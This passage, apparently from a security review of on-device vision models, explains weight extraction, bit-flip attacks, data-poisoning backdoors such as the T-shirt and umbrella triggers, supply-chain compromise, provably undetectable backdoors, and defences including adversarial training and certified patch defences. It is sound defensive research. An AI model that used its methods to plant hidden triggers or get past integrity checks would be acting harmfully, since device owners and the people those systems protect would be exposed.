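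A manufacturer can also compile a model into machine code, leaving no separate model file on the device. This hides the weights from a casual search, but a determined attacker can still recover them. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the operation each part of the machine code performed, and recovered the weights by monitoring the program's memory. It rebuilt 88 compiled models almost exactly. For another eight, which had quantised weights, the rebuilt version's top answer was correct 72% of the time on average.

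Large companies leave models readable too. Of the 1,137 model files that Agyemang and colleagues collected from Apple's systems, 368 had readable weights. Many of the files are copies of the same model for different products, so there are fewer separate models than files. An attack developed on an iPhone's model also works on an iPad that has the identical file.

### Changing weights and adding layers

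An attacker who can write to the model file may be able to change the model's answers without crafting a misleading input. On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed four weights (16 bytes) in a model that decides whether to group a user's events or show the most recent one. The altered model switched its answer on seven of eight test inputs and scored both answers equally on the eighth.

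In a second model, which predicts whether someone will use a widget, they reversed the signs of the weights in the last layer, a change of 64 bytes. Every answer changed from "not engaged" to "engaged". Such a small edit is enough because reversing every weight and the constant in the weighted sum from earlier turns the score *s* into −*s*, so a confidence of 0.95 that a person is present becomes 0.05.

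The phone loaded both altered files without an error. Apple protects these files with a seal on the part of the storage that holds the operating system, and the device checks the seal when it starts. The researchers had to make the edits on a jailbroken device, one on which they had already defeated Apple's restrictions. A restart restored the original models, although an attacker who controlled the start-up process could probably make the changes permanent. The researchers tested the models directly and did not check whether the phone's own suggestions changed.

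Other attacks leave a model's ordinary answers alone and add a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. According to *SoK*, a method called DeepPayload takes a finished model apart, adds a small branch that looks for the trigger, and puts the model back together. The result works roughly like

*F*(*x*) = (1 − *g*(*x*)) · *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) · *t*

where *f* is the original model, *t* is the attacker's chosen answer, and *g* is close to 1 when the trigger is in the picture and close to 0 otherwise. Tests with ordinary pictures would show nothing unusual, but someone who compared the model's structure with the original would find the extra layers.

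A newer method, TYPHON, avoids leaving that evidence by rewriting selected weights without changing the model's structure. It needs no training, but the attacker has to find the few weights that cause the desired change without disrupting the model's other behavior. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter the code that resizes or rotates pictures before they reach it, much as HiddenLayer's researchers changed only the Wyze camera's configuration files.

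An attacker gains little by changing the model on their own camera. To affect someone else, the attacker must first break into that person's device, for example through command injection, or persuade that person to install an altered app.

### Flipping single bits in memory

A device copies its model from storage into memory before running it, and an attacker may be able to change that copy without touching the file. Each 8-bit weight consists of eight bits, *b*₇ to *b*₀, each either 0 or 1, and usually stands for the whole number

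−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + 32*b*₅ + … + *b*₀

Flipping the last bit of a signed 8-bit weight changes it by one step, but flipping the first bit changes it by 128 steps, so a 5 becomes −123. The network may use that weight at every position in the picture, and the error then passes through all the later layers.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) looked for the most damaging bits in several image classifiers. It used the gradient to rank the bits in each layer, tested the top candidates, flipped the one that raised the error most and repeated the search. The table shows how many flips it took to bring each network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below 0.2% (random guessing gives 0.1%).

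| Network | Bits that store the weights | Flips needed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 480 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | about 200 million | 11 |

ResNet-18 was 69.5% accurate before the attack, and changing about one bit in seven million destroyed that accuracy. This result applies to an attacker who knows the weights and can flip any bit they choose.

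The best-known way to flip bits in memory from software is Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker can't flip every bit this way, because only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested how much this matters, using 400 maps of vulnerable cells for each setting. When the 2019 search could flip any bit, it reduced four networks to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips, but MobileNetV1, a network small enough for cameras, still classified 50.3% of the test pictures correctly. When the search could flip only the vulnerable cells, most of its planned flips were impossible. The paper's own method, CoarseHammer, works without knowledge of the weights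 and reached chance accuracy more often than three earlier methods on every network tested.

This makes the attack more realistic than the 2019 figures alone did, but maps of weak memory cells do not show how often it would succeed on a particular camera. The attacker also needs to run a program on the device. An intruder with full control could more easily edit the model file, so bit flips are most useful to an attacker who can run only a restricted program, such as an ordinary phone app. A camera that runs only its maker's software gives attackers fewer chances to do this.

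An owner would probably notice an attack that left a detector guessing. Targeted attacks are more dangerous because they make the network mistake one chosen category for another and try to leave its other results unchanged. *DeepNcode* (2024) proposes encoding the stored weights to protect them against both kinds of attack.

### Memory errors in the code around the model

The hand-written code around a neural network can still have memory errors, even if the network's arithmetic is memory-safe, as "Software 2.0" claims. That code has to read both the model file, which sets the sizes of the network's grids of numbers, and pictures that may come from strangers.

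Agyemang and colleagues found that loading one of Apple's own models, which recognises hand gestures, crashes the program that loads it. A library called BNNS, which prepares the network's arithmetic for the processor, reads 378 rows of weights, but the researchers saw no effective check that the file contains that many. The library reads past the end of the file until it reaches memory that the program is not allowed to use, and the operating system then stops the program. The crash occurred in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad Pro.

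The error resembles the missing length check in TP-Link's Tapo cameras, but it does less harm because the library only reads the extra memory and does not overwrite it. Apple reproduced the crash and replied that it does not cross a security boundary, because a program that loads the model crashes only itself. The researchers agree. They suspected it might also affect the system service that analyses photographs, but that service ran for 13.7 hours without crashing.

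Researchers have found more serious errors in the code that reads pictures. In 2016, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues examined OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, for their paper *Summoning Demons*. They found two flaws, CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517, in which a valid JPEG corrupts memory when the program releases the grid that held the picture. Attackers have used similar errors in other image software to run their own code.

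The same researchers also looked for errors that make a program give a wrong answer without crashing. They used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records any crashes. A face-detection program does not normally crash when it misses a face, so they changed it to crash whenever it found none. Starting from a photograph of a face, the fuzzing tool produced a picture that a person would still recognise as a face but in which OpenCV did not detect one.

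An error in the code that decodes JPEG files caused this by giving the recognition step a damaged picture, although the result looks like an adversarial example. A programmer can fix such an error, so a manufacturer that investigates a missed detection should check what the model received before retraining it.

Someone in front of a camera controls the scene but not the bytes of a file, so they cannot exploit a JPEG error of this kind. A phone that opens pictures from strangers is much more exposed. To exploit a flaw in the code that reads the model file, an attacker must supply the file, perhaps through an insecure update. Below the runtime, a hand-written driver passes data to the accelerator. Drivers often have the same privileges as the operating system, so a missing length check there could give an attacker control of the whole device.

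### What protection costs and how it fails

Manufacturers can protect a model in several ways. The overheads in the table come from *SoK*, which collected them from tests of particular designs, mostly on phones.

| Protection | What it makes harder | Cost in one tested design | How researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash check | Changing the file | App starts 449 milliseconds later on average | Defeating the system's seal on a jailbroken device |
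| Encryption | Copying the file from storage | No figure given | Copying the decrypted model from memory |
| Obfuscation | Understanding the model's structure and weights | About 20% more memory | Observing the model while it runs |
| Secure hardware area | Copying the model from ordinary memory | First word from a language model takes 5–28% longer | Comparing disguised weights with a public model |

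To sign a model, the manufacturer calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the company. The device recalculates the hash and checks the signature before it loads the model. Agyemang and colleagues say that a hash check on each file would have caught all their edits with little overhead. The check should also cover the files that contain labels and thresholds. It cannot detect bits that flip after loading.

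The start-up delay in the table comes from MMGuard, a design that combines such a check with a key that unlocks the weights only for the right app. Its automatic tool worked on 37 of 43 apps. But MMGuard's checks run inside the app, so an attacker who controls the phone can study the code and try to remove the checks.

Obfuscation disguises a model by renaming its parts, adding useless layers or transforming the weights. The model must still produce the right answers, so the correct calculation takes place somewhere in memory. DynaMO, a stronger design, reduced the share of recoverable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory.

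A trusted execution environment is a secure area of the processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. Running the whole model there gives the best protection, but the area often has little memory and cannot easily use the accelerator. Many designs therefore keep only a few sensitive parts of the model inside and send disguised weights to the faster hardware outside.

An attack called ArrowMatch exploits this compromise. Suppose a company lightly retrains a public language model, and its device disguises each row of weights by multiplying it by a secret positive number. The similarity in direction between a disguised row *a* and a row *b* from the public model is

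cos *θ* = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|)

The secret number changes the length of *a* but cancels out of this fraction. Retraining changed the weights only slightly, so each disguised row still points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart, and the attacker can match the two. A defence called ArrowCloak also randomises the directions, which adds about 46% overhead compared with the same design without the disguise.

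Hiding a small number of well-chosen weights may be enough to make a stolen copy of a model useless. A design called NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in secure hardware, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. The bit-flip attack also depends on a model's sensitivity to changes in a few weights.

Cheap devices have fewer ways to protect a model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey which concluded that obfuscation, and even the encryption that websites use, take too much computing power for microcontrollers, the small processors in the simplest devices. Microcontrollers can still check the firmware's signature when they start, and block outsiders from reading the chip's internal memory. That block does not protect a model on a separate memory chip, like the one HiddenLayer's researchers removed from a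 Wyze V4 and read.

Some companies may settle for proving afterwards that their model was stolen. *THEMIS* changes selected weights so that a stolen model gives recognisable answers to secret test inputs. This watermark can help a company in court, but it does not stop anyone from using the copied weights to design an adversarial patch.

Research on defences has concentrated on model theft. Among the 71 studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

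## Behaviour planted during training or in the supply chain

Signing a model does not protect against a backdoor planted before release, because the manufacturer signs the model with the backdoor already in it. An attacker can plant one through the training examples, the training software or a ready-made model that the manufacturer downloads and adapts.

### How a trigger gets into the weights

Suppose a company is training a model to recognise road signs. An attacker adds a yellow sticker to the stop signs in a small share of the training pictures and labels those signs as speed limits. This is called data poisoning, and the sticker is the trigger. Training then reduces the total error

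Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y*′)

The first sum covers ordinary pictures *x* with their correct labels *y*. The second covers poisoned pictures *T*(*x*), which contain the sticker, with the false label *y*′. A model can make both sums small by learning what ordinary signs look like and that a yellow sticker means a speed limit. The training algorithm works correctly, and the code contains no error.

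A standard accuracy test will probably miss this planted behaviour. Suppose the finished model correctly labels 95% of ordinary pictures but mislabels every picture containing the trigger, a sticker that appears by chance in one of every 100,000 pictures. A test on 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of including none with the sticker. One such picture would lower the score by only about 0.01 percentage points, while the choice of test pictures typically shifts it by about 0.2 points. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would need about 300,000 pictures, and the resulting mistake would be one among about 15,000.

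### A Post-it note on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a Faster R-CNN detector using a set of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. They trained one backdoored model for each of three triggers, all about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | – |
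| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The model with the flower trigger scored slightly higher on ordinary signs than the model trained without a backdoor. The model with the bomb trigger scored almost three points lower, but a customer who had paid someone else to train it would have no clean model to compare it with.

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how reliably.

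### A T-shirt from an online shop

Hiding a person is harder than changing a label, because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each person and the attack has to suppress them all. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Dangerous Cloak* with a blue T-shirt that had a cartoon bear on the front and cost about $3.50. They filmed volunteers in this and other shirts, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue one. They then added 502 of these pictures to a public training set, where they made up about 3% of the total.

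The poisoned YOLOv3 detector scored 86.1 on ordinary test pictures, and the clean version scored 86.2. Three poisoned detectors missed a person wearing a particular colour of shirt with a bear on it in at least 98% of frames. The videos were filmed on a basketball court with more than ten people, at depths of up to ten metres. The detectors still detected people wearing the same shirt in other colours, and they detected the wearer again when the wearer turned around and the bear was out of sight.

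The printed patterns described earlier had to exploit weaknesses the detector already had, so they often looked strange and failed at a distance. An attacker who can influence training can choose an ordinary object and teach the detector to respond to it. Only a small share of the training pictures needs to be poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that, in a test with another clothing pattern, the success rate was 58% when 1% of the training data was poisoned, 78% at 2% and 85% at 5%. Poisoning half of the data raised the rate only to 90%.

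Poisoned data does not work on every detector. Faster R-CNN still detected the person in the blue T-shirt in most frames, and the attack's success rate was usually below 5%. Ma and colleagues raised the average to as much as 94% by also changing the training procedure, which an attacker who supplies only data cannot do.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that poisoning data alone is generally an unreliable way to attack detectors. They also found a flaw in how earlier studies counted success. An older attack made detectors give a false label to more than 99% of the marked objects, but the detectors still reported the correct label as well for 45% to 76% of them. A car that detects both a speed limit sign and a stop sign at the same spot may still stop.

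Their own attack assumes control over training and adds a penalty for every box that correctly identifies an object with the trigger:

−log(1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(*z* − *τ*))))

Here *z* is the detector's raw score for the correct category and *τ* is a limit the attacker sets. The penalty is almost zero when *z* is far below *τ*, 0.7 when they are equal and 5 when *z* is 5 higher, so training lowers the correct category's score. Across four detectors, the attack hid 93% to 98% of signs with a digitally added blue square. With physical squares on real signs, it hid 60% to 85%.

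The trigger's position matters too. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with the trigger always in the top-left corner of the picture. When they moved the trigger to 144 positions across the picture, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. They therefore photographed a mug from several sides and inserted the photographs into training pictures at many sizes and positions.

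A sticker on a road sign affects every passing car that runs the backdoored model until someone removes it. *FIGhost* (2025) proposes fluorescent ink as the trigger instead, partly to give the attacker more control over when the attack happens.

Models that don't process images can also have backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a fault detector that works normally until its input data contains the trigger.

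### From a downloaded dataset to a finished camera

A small camera maker typically downloads a public model, retrains it on its own pictures with a free software package, compresses the result and compiles it for the camera's chip. An attacker could plant hidden behaviour at any of these stages.

The dataset is the first place where an attacker can plant a backdoor. A company may pay contractors to draw and label boxes around the objects in its training pictures, and *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor without altering a single picture. The trigger was a person under an umbrella. The researchers found 1,779 suitable pictures among the 118,287 in a public training set and deleted the person's label or changed it to "stop sign". In nine videos filmed with a phone, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They tested only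 two YOLO detectors, so the attack may work less well on models like Faster R-CNN.

Such a common trigger is also easier to notice. If umbrellas were equally common in a test set of 5,000 pictures, about 75 would contain the trigger. The overall score would hardly change, but a manufacturer that counted missed people with umbrellas separately would see the problem. This check fails if the same contractor also mislabelled the test pictures, because the test would then count each missed person as a correct result.

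Checking the labels does not catch every poisoned training example either. *Mirage* (2026) attacks lidar detectors with training scans whose labels are all correct, and *TransCAB* (2022) uses pictures with correct-looking annotations to hide people from cameras.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a model that others download and retrain. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign model to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean pictures. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor that was retrained in the same way. The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. When the researchers amplified by a factor of 20 the units that responded to the trigger before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary signs.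 The T-shirt attack also survived in a pretrained CenterNet detector, where it succeeded 78% of the time on average.

Attackers have already compromised a package at the training stage. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker published four altered versions of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for object detection, between 4 and 7 December 2024. Anyone who installed one also got a program that used their computer to mine cryptocurrency. The altered versions were online for more than 12 hours.

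The attacker first got into the automated process that builds the Ultralytics package on GitHub, according to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, the public index where developers download Python packages. The attacker then obtained a token, a kind of password for programs, that allowed uploads to PyPI. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, adds that the project had failed to replace tokens that were already compromised.

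The mining program was easy to notice. One user reported that the published code differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that their processor was running at 100%. An attacker with the same access could have changed the training code so that it added a trigger to a few pictures in every hundred. This would hardly affect processor use, but comparing the two copies of the code would have revealed it. An update would remove the infected package, but any detector trained with it would keep the backdoor.

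Attackers can also exploit compression, because it changes the weights after the manufacturer has tested them. In the earlier example of quantisation, rounding changed each weight by at most 0.01. In a model that nobody has tampered with, these changes mostly cancel. For 1,000 weights that each multiply an input of 1, they typically shift the sum by about 0.2. An attacker who chose the original weights could place each one close to the point where rounding changes direction, so that the changes all go the same way and add up to almost 10. The original model could then behave normally even when the trigger is present, and the backdoor would appear only in the compressed version. A manufacturer should therefore inspect the compressed model as well as the original.

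The compiler turns the model into instructions for the camera's chip. A tampered compiler could leave the model file clean but add a branch that looks for a trigger, much as DeepPayload does to a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a related kind of backdoor that is part of a model's structure, for example in one of the functions between its layers. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not reveal this kind of backdoor.

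### A hidden account and a hidden trigger

A programmer can also plant a backdoor in hand-written code, for example by adding an account that the owner doesn't know about. A reviewer with the source code can read the login routine and find the extra account. Finding it without the source code takes more work, but the firmware must still contain the name and password check. A programmer can then delete the account and confirm that the login fails.

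A set of weights contains no line of code that a reviewer could identify as a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in their traffic-sign model that became active only when the trigger was present, but they did so by comparing pictures with and without the trigger, and a reviewer does not know what the trigger is.

A hidden account usually gives an attacker more power than a trigger planted in the model. The account may give access to the video, the settings and the rest of the home network, while the trigger changes only what the model recognises. But the attacker has to connect to the device to use the account, which may leave a record in a log. An attacker can use the trigger without connecting, for example by wearing a T-shirt that displays it.

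It is also harder to prove that a backdoor in a model is deliberate. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own, by learning misleading shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. They call these "natural" trojans. If an investigator finds that a blue T-shirt hides people from a camera, the cause might be sabotage or an accident of the training data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

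*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an inspector cannot always find a backdoor, whatever test they use. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input so that the model gives an answer the company chooses.

Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model works like this:

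*F*(*x*) = the attacker's answer if *x* contains a valid signature, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is the honest model and *F* is the backdoored version. An inspector who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between them. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs does not help the inspector produce new ones. This method works with any model, but its guarantee does not cover an inspector who can examine the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

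The second method withstands a full inspection. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the later weights. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. An inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers could still recognise the pattern only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

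Both proofs depend on unproven but widely accepted assumptions about what computers cannot do efficiently. The proof against full inspection covers only simple networks, not the deep detectors in cameras. The signature method also works better on files than on physical scenes, because lighting and sensor noise would probably destroy a signature held up to a camera. A camera maker might therefore still be able to detect the T-shirt backdoor, but a clean test result can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe.

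Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature backdoor survive it. They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This can disrupt the attacker's small changes to the input, but the defender has to know how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make larger changes to get past the defence.

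### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The idea is to avoid ever giving the model the attacker's input. Suppose the correct answer is known to follow a linear rule, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. The defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the answers. Each question looks random by itself, so neither is likely to contain a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is correct at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new random values makes it more reliable.

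This method works around the 2022 result only when the correct answers follow a suitable rule. Nobody knows such a rule for whether a photograph contains a person, and adding a random picture to a photograph usually ruins it, so for now the method is of little use to a camera maker.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide the trigger rule with cryptography. If the model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded with a simple secret key, and both stayed at chance level with a cryptographic one.

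This does not contradict the 2022 result, whose backdoors enter through the weights or the random numbers. It is also hard for a manufacturer to apply, because the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. A camera maker might get some after investigating a burglary, but probably not before shipping the product.

### Current tests and repairs

The largest effort to find such backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its research teams received hundreds of models and had to identify those with a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, two approaches worked best.

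One of them, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison, but the signs become too faint in large ones. The other, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible label *y*, a computer looks for a pattern *t* and a mask *m* that minimise

Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *m*·*t*), *y*) + *λ*|*m*|

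The mask determines which part of each picture *x* the pattern covers, and *λ* sets the penalty for covering a larger area. If a tiny pattern makes the model give almost every picture the same label, the model is suspicious. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it takes much more computing power, and natural trojans can look like planted ones.

A search for a small pattern may also miss other kinds of trigger. The umbrella backdoor evaded three detection methods, including one based on trigger inversion, because its trigger is the position of one object relative to another.

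Laboratory results can also make detection look easier than it would be for a manufacturer. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a test set of 288 models, three-quarters of them backdoored. Backdoors are probably rare in practice. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had one, a test that caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would produce more than 100 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

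Methods for removing backdoors are less advanced than methods for detecting them. The simplest is to retrain the model briefly on clean pictures. Dunnett and colleagues did this with 50 or 100 pictures of traffic signs, and in most cases their hiding attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. They knew of no removal method that worked on every type of detector. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) has since proposed one of the approaches they left untested. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

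A manufacturer that suspects a backdoor can discard the model and train a new one from random weights, with data and software it trusts. This is safer than repairing the old model but expensive, and the new model's safety still depends on how well the manufacturer has checked the data and software.

It is unclear whether any device on sale has ever contained a deliberate backdoor in its weights. In the T-shirt, umbrella and traffic-sign attacks, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and the summary of the TrojAI findings includes no case in a shipped product. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because few manufacturers publish their weights or training data, and a well-made backdoor would pass the tests that most of them run. In the Ultralytics case, attackers reached the software that developers use to train detectors, but they used it to mine cryptocurrency.

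## Making recognition harder to fool

Training a new model on trusted data removes a planted backdoor, but attackers can still fool the new model with adversarial examples. The manufacturer can make the model more resistant or design the device so that one wrong answer does little harm. Making models more resistant has been slow and has taken a lot of resources, and the best results are against tiny changes to every pixel, not printed patterns. Checks outside the model can protect the device even if the model is easy to fool, as long as the same attack does not also defeat the checks.

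### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, a computer attacks the model at every training step and then adjusts the weights to get the attacked pictures right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe this as one optimisation inside another:

min over *w* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

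Here *w* stands for the weights of the model *f*, *L* is the error, and *δ* is a change of at most 8/255 to each value in a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change that raises the error most. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep even this worst error low.

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers usually approximate the solution with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They have to repeat this attack as the weights change, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

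Researchers often compare such models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. The public ranking RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. A normally trained network gets none of the attacked pictures right.

Adversarially trained networks do far better. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that *MeanSparse* holds the record. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) developed it by taking the best network by Bartoldson's group and adding a step that removes small variations in its internal values. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives figures for a much smaller network.

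| Adversarially trained network | Weights | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network in *Robust Alignment* | About 11 million | 81.1% | 50.1% |
| Medium network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 79 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Best network by Bartoldson and colleagues | More than 316 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network, modified by Amini and colleagues | More than 316 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |

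Even the record holder gets a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. It also does worse on ordinary pictures than the best normally trained model, which reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A camera maker that used it would have to accept more missed visitors and false alarms every day to guard against an attack that may never come.

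More computing power helps only up to a point. The best network by Bartoldson's group required more than 10²¹ operations and 300 million artificial training pictures just to sort tiny images into ten categories. Based on hundreds of training runs, the group predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

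Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, so a correct answer was hardly possible. This is a rough estimate because so few people took part and none were from outside the team.

### Limits for small devices

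At one byte per weight, the small network in the table needs about 11 megabytes and the medium one 79, but the Raspberry Pi camera's chip has only 8.4 megabytes of memory. A camera with such a chip has to use a model smaller than any in the table or send its pictures to a larger model in the cloud.

A manufacturer can compensate a little by training a small model for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a model half the size of the most efficient one for a given amount of training computation needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same result. But the extra computation grows as the model shrinks further, and a camera's detector may be dozens of times smaller than the best models.

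Faster training methods can fail without warning through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks but still resists the weak attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast method produced a robust small network in only half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 50.45% under attack. A manufacturer that didn't test against stronger attacks could ship one of the failed models.

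Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a network trained to resist small changes spread over the whole picture fell below 10% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount. A smaller network trained against changes to a few pixels still got about a third of its answers right.

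A printed patch is closer to the second kind of change because it strongly alters a limited area. Developers can train a model on pictures that contain patches, but *IPG* (2025) notes that this is difficult because a patch can appear anywhere in the picture.

### A guarantee from random noise

Accuracy under AutoAttack shows only that four particular attacks failed. A guarantee must cover every possible attack within a stated limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes randomised smoothing, which gives such a guarantee for almost any classifier. The device makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

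Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* and a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the answer "person". An attacker who changes the original picture moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with *σ*, so the share of "person" answers cannot fall far. In the worst case, it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − |*δ*|/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z* standard deviations, Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation, and |*δ*| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. "Person" remains the majority answer as long as the result is above one half, which is true for every change smaller than

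*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and *R* is about 0.32. *R* limits the combined change to the whole image, not the change to each pixel value. If a change of this size is spread evenly over the 344,064 values of a 448 × 256 colour image, each value changes by 0.32/√344,064, or about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The step from one grey level to the next in an ordinary image file is about seven times as large.

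The guarantee applies even less to a printed patch, which changes thousands of colour values. Turning just one of them from black to full brightness is a change of 1, three times the largest change the guarantee covers.

The device must also estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, a developer who wants 99.9% confidence can claim only that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives an *R* of about 0.62. Processing 1,000 copies would take about three seconds at the 3.1 milliseconds that Sony reported for a small network, and a visitor may have left the picture by then. More noise increases the possible radius but also makes the picture harder to recognise.

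### Guarantees against patches

A different method hides parts of the picture instead of adding noise. *PatchCleanser* (2021) assumes that an attacker can put a patch with any pattern anywhere in the picture, but only up to a known size. The defender prepares a set of masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

The device first runs the model once with each mask. If every masked copy gets the same label, the device accepts that label, because one of those copies has the patch covered. Disagreement suggests that a patch is present, so the device tries every possible second mask on each copy with a minority label. If a copy's label never changes, the device accepts that label. If no minority label passes this test, the device keeps the majority label.

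Developers can check in advance which pictures this procedure protects. If the model labels a clean picture correctly under every combination of two masks, no patch within the size limit can change the final answer. A wrong minority label will fail when the second mask covers the patch, while the correct label will pass because the first mask already covers it. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the share of test pictures that pass this two-mask check is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack.

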